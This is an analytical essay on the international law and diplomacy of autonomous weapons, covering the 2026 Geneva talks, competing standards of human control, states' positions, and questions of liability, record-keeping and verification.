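Even with the right software version, engineers may be unable to explain fully why a neural network scored irrigation pipes as launch rails. They can still rerun the stored images with the pipes removed and see whether the score falls. Most questions about liability do not require a complete explanation. To judge the commander, a court needs to know about the two error reports and the limits on the drone's use, both of which are in plain language. The lack of a full explanation is a bigger problem when a court must decide what people could have foreseen, because a defendant can say that nobody could have predicted this particular error.

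Secrecy is the bigger obstacle. Lewis describes a "double black box", in which armed forces enclose opaque technology in military secrecy. The state that fired the missile holds nearly all the records in the table, and the Rome Statute lets a state resist handing over information if disclosure would harm its national security. An army can have good reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who learned how the recogniser fails could disguise launchers as farm lorries. Those reasons justify showing the records only to a judge or independent investigator with a security clearance, but they don't justify failing to keep records.

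Missing files usually help the accused in a criminal trial, because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A state may find it harder to benefit from failing to produce evidence. In 1949, after British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the territory where the proof would have been. The neighbouring state could make a similar argument about the drone's logs if it could find a court with jurisdiction over the dispute.

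## Do states need new international rules on human control?

No treaty specifically requires states to keep an autonomous weapon's logs or limits how long it may search for targets. If an autonomous drone killed farm workers in a neighbouring state, that state could ask a court for the logs, but the other side might not have kept them. Diplomats have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties agree that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, but disagree about whether it already requires a human decision for each attack, what rules to add, and whether those should be binding.

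### From guiding principles to agreed elements

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles, which confirm that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons but leave open what a person has to do before or during an attack. At the convention's Review Conference in 2021, most parties wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The convention works by consensus, however, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia, the United States, India and Israel did the most to prevent negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed two years of work on a non-binding code of conduct, which won little support, and the conference agreed only to ten more days of talks.

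In 2023 the parties avoided the deadlock by asking a group of governmental experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument" and postponing the hardest question, whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text and spent two and a half years revising it with the delegations.

Delegates spent much of the final week on single words. On 3 September 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Belgium's delegate asked for no further cuts, saying that "the only way to build from here is up". More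 cuts followed, which Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes to Russia and the United States, among others. The group adopted the remaining text by consensus on 4 September.

### What the September text covers

The definition depends on what a system can do. Broadly, a weapon is autonomous if it can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. Shortly before the group adopted the text, in den Bosch put its understanding of the definition on record in a United Nations session. The system's purpose and main function do not matter. As in Directive 3000.09, a crew has chosen the targets if it picks out a particular formation, but not if it gives the system only a category.

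A drone that finds and attacks one model of rocket launcher is therefore autonomous under both texts. The texts may differ over systems with more than one mode. Patriot seems to meet the Geneva definition even in semi-automatic mode, because it is capable of firing without approval. A drone that can find and attack targets on its own after losing its radio link would also meet that definition, even if its crew normally chooses the targets.

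The definition excludes software that only recommends targets, so a treaty built on it would not cover such software. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a German report on the talks, points out that this excludes target selection of the kind Israel used in Gaza. It would also exclude the list of recommended targets that included the school in Minab.

On human control, the text affirms that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law in armed conflict. Italy's delegate told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that people can exercise them "directly or indirectly", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A commander could therefore exercise control by setting limits before launch, with nobody watching the weapon afterwards. The text also contains measures against bias and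 measures to keep people accountable. Several provisions in the chair's earlier drafts did not survive:

| Provision that the group dropped | What it could have changed for a team |
|---|---|
| Weapons should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable | Engineers would have to show how often a recogniser is wrong, and keep data that explain a strike |
| A person must authorise material changes to the mission or targets | A drone could not add a new type of vehicle to its own target list |
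| Lawyers should review significant modifications | An update that doubled wrong flags on civilian vehicles would go back for review |
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | A commander who did not know the traffic on a road could not send the drone there |

Brazil told the preparatory meeting that the last of these already follows from existing law. Leaving it out does not remove the underlying duty, but it makes the text a poor guide to the law for commanders.

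### Three standards for the same drone

Negotiators and officials have used three main phrases for the human role. Suppose an army wants to send out the drone described earlier, which hunts rocket launchers for two hours and has no radio link.

Campaigners and many states prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) proposes a general duty to retain such control and a ban on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without it. The phrase has no agreed definition, but Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component. The commander would have to know which farm vehicles the recogniser confuses with launchers, and be able to limit what the drone does when it confuses them. A two-hour flight over a public road would probably fail this test. The army could add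 a radio link, or confine the drone to a few minutes over a place it had just searched.

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", would allow the team to use the drone more or less as designed. Senior officials would have to approve it, and the commander would choose the target type, area and duration, but the standard sets no limit on any of those three.

The chair's drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" allows less supervision over an empty sea than over a town. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of December 2025) lists measures states should take to achieve this control. A person must assess the legal obligations. Users must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission. It must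 also allow timely deactivation or be able to shut down or destroy itself, so a timer on the drone would meet this last requirement.

| Standard | Could the army use the drone? | What the team would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Probably not over a public road | Learn how the recogniser fails; add a link or cut the flight to minutes |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Yes, if officials approve it | Choose a target type, area and duration, and record the approval |
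| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Yes, within tight limits | Make a legal assessment, cap the number of attacks, and fit a timer |

Delegates describing the adopted text mostly call its standard "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". The change may matter to Washington, because at the March session (covered in Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*) the American delegation opposed the phrase "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. A commander could exercise good faith and care without having the power to intervene.

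### The case for binding rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants rules that go beyond existing law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposes banning any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects these weapons to spread. Armed groups could acquire them, and so could police forces, which human rights law allows to use lethal force only as a last resort.

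A flat ban is easier to apply than the existing rules on attacks, because a lieutenant can follow it without estimating anything. It would also prohibit some attacks that are lawful now, such as one on soldiers in a trench with no civilians for miles. The ICRC's proposal would therefore give up some lawful force to prevent mistakes. States can reasonably choose to do that, as they did with blinding lasers, but the choice doesn't follow from the law of armed conflict.

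The states that want a treaty care more about having the same rules for everyone. Austria told the preparatory meeting that it wants to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". New Zealand said binding rules would provide a durable framework. Durability is a strong argument for a treaty, since an American president can order a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 in 90 days, and British ministers can change their policy without a vote in Parliament.

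Supporters also think states have talked for long enough. The ICRC's delegate repeatedly described the expert group's old mandate as finished. Norway argued that states could settle the missing provisions during negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year.

### The American case

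The United States says it is too early to write an instrument because experts have not yet worked out in enough detail how existing law applies. It told the preparatory meeting that they needed more time to study how the existing rules govern the use of these weapons and when a modified system needs a new review. It proposed several years of work with more sessions, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how each state meets its obligations.

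During the September session, its delegate also insisted that the text state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that is not law. States are party to different treaties, so a sentence that is binding law for France may be only a recommendation for the United States. The concern is legitimate because a loosely worded summary could leave soldiers unsure which of two versions of the same rule to follow.

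Another argument for waiting is that a ban written with today's sensors in mind might rule out a later weapon that would spare more civilians. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly expressed concern about autonomous weapons but also recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances.

That argument is stronger against bans than against duties to test, review or keep records, because those duties would not stop anyone from building a more accurate weapon. Directive 3000.09 already requires a new senior review when an approved weapon changes substantially. If the United States promised other countries that it would conduct a legal review in such cases, it would give up little except the freedom to drop the practice later.

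### Russia, China, India and Ukraine

Russia accepts that human control helps armed forces comply with the law, but says each state should decide what form that control takes. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big advantages. But a standard cannot restrain armies if each one sets its own. For example, the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July would count as being under human control if Russia considers programming a target list to be control.

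China's position is less firm than Russia's. In 2021 it was one of 40 countries that wanted new law, but China wanted that law to cover only the use of autonomous weapons. Such a rule would let China develop and stockpile them, and a government under pressure in a war could abandon the rule within a day. In September China supported the "continuous development of rules" under the convention and a next mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not ask for treaty negotiations.

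India argues that states "inhabit different security realities". It does not want rules to stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research, and it opposes parallel sets of rules outside the convention. It wants the expert group to continue and to have enough time, partly so that states can compare how they apply the agreed elements. Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival, was among the 40 countries that wanted new law in 2021.

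Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one in November, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that cites The Guardian. Its army depends heavily on AI-guided drones, but the Geneva definition would not cover most of them, because a drone that only finishes an attack on a target its pilot has marked does not select targets. The definition would cover drones that pick a new target when jamming cuts off the pilot, and Ukraine might find those harder to give up.

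### The November 2026 mandate

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the Review Conference of 16–20 November to open negotiations. By the end, more than 95 states had expressed support for a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots figures reported by the Turkish broadcaster Anews. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The conference did not carry out its regular review of the existing protocols.

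On 21 November, the parties agreed that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The United States had wanted five years, according to HeadTopics. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a treaty was "still open", Anews reports. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the decision "pushing the can down the road", according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

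The new mandate goes further than the last one because it requires the experts to produce an instrument, not only its elements. But the mandate concerns how to apply and implement the existing law of armed conflict, and a detailed guide would serve that purpose at least as well as a treaty with new bans. Any party can also still block a binding protocol in 2028.

### The votes in New York

In October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. It had the support of 163 states. The committee's first resolution on the subject, approved in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, only expressed concern and asked for a report. Russia and India voted against that text and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves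 New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Support has held steady since then, although the request has become much stronger.

Resolutions of this kind are not binding, and an "instrument" does not have to be a treaty. That may help explain why 163 states backed the resolution but fewer than 100 backed a treaty in Geneva. But the General Assembly decides by vote, so its members could start treaty talks there without Russian or American consent.

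Separate UN talks will cover military AI more broadly. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold these informal exchanges in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States and Russia voted against. The exchanges could cover the targeting software that the talks on autonomous weapons leave out.

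### Promises without a treaty

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons. Endorsing states promise legal reviews, testing, training, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Those commitments would have helped the team in the farm strike, because its recogniser had never been tested on farm vehicles. But the declaration is not binding, and its final version calls for people to exercise "appropriate care", which is hard to measure.

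Summits on responsible military AI have produced similar texts. At The Hague in February 2023, 57 states, including China, joined a call to action. About 60 endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not sign.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports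 that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell what "involved" means or which decisions it covers. If it means that a person must approve each attack, the promise is stricter than Directive 3000.09 and would rule out Patriot's automatic mode. If setting a timer is enough, the promise may change nothing. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published an agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even a published agreement has limited effect on later policy. In December 2025, under Trump, the United States voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, although the resolution went further than the 2024 agreement.

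### Could anyone check?

Piloted and autonomous drones can use the same hardware, so an inspector would have to examine the software to tell them apart, and an update could change that software overnight. But Türkiye stated for the record in September that nothing in the Geneva text requires states to share source code or training data, and other states with arms industries would probably resist inspections too.

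The difficulty of verifying compliance is a serious objection to a treaty that works like nuclear arms control, where each side gives up weapons because it can count the other's. It is a weaker objection to rules on conduct. Neither the ban on attacking civilians nor the protocol on blinding lasers has inspectors, yet armies have largely respected the protocol. Investigators use wreckage, witnesses and records to work out afterwards what happened.

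Some rules would also be easier to check than others. If an autonomous drone attacks soldiers on foot, the survivors and the wreckage may be enough to show a breach of a ban on targeting people. But if a rule set a minimum confidence score for target-recognition software, a breach would leave no evidence outside the software. A duty to keep logs would help in checking both rules, because a state that could not produce logs after a disputed strike would already have broken that duty.

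### What if rivals stay out?

Singapore argued in September that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" without the states with significant capabilities. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines provides evidence for and against this. Most of the world joined it and mines became much rarer, even though the United States, Russia and China never signed. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear Russia.

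Whether it matters that rivals follow a rule depends on how much an army loses by following it. Testing target-recognition software and limiting the area where a drone operates also reduce friendly fire, so an army benefits even if its enemy does neither. But an outnumbered army might want thousands of drones that can find infantry when jamming cuts off their pilots, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would make it give them up while a rival outside the treaty kept them. The ban would affect missile defence much less, because a missile is a military objective by nature and even the ICRC's proposed limits would allow an autonomous system to engage it.

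A treaty without the major powers could still set useful standards for testing, review and record-keeping. But a ban that makes its members give up a real advantage needs their rivals to join too, or members confident enough to accept the risk.

### Does vague wording help?

Vague wording can help states agree on a law, and the law can still be useful. The laws of war already use vague words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and armies have based training, advice and court cases on them. If a protocol required "control and human judgment", the meaning of that phrase could become clearer in the same way. The United States might accept such a phrase, though it would reject "meaningful human control".

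But the existing terms gained their meaning from decades of practice, and states are already recording different meanings for the new ones. Türkiye said that the September text sets no new standard and does not require constant direct control. According to HeadTopics, Germany wants to ban weapons that are completely outside human control and regulate the rest. A ban worded that way might win every vote without prohibiting anything, because somebody always chooses where and when to launch a weapon, and it is hard to think of one any army would buy that fits the description.

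A vague general principle does the least harm when it comes with precise duties. The experts could leave "control" undefined and still require a time limit for each mission, a new legal review after any significant change to target recognition, and a record of why the weapon struck. Commanders could follow those rules without an agreed definition of the word.
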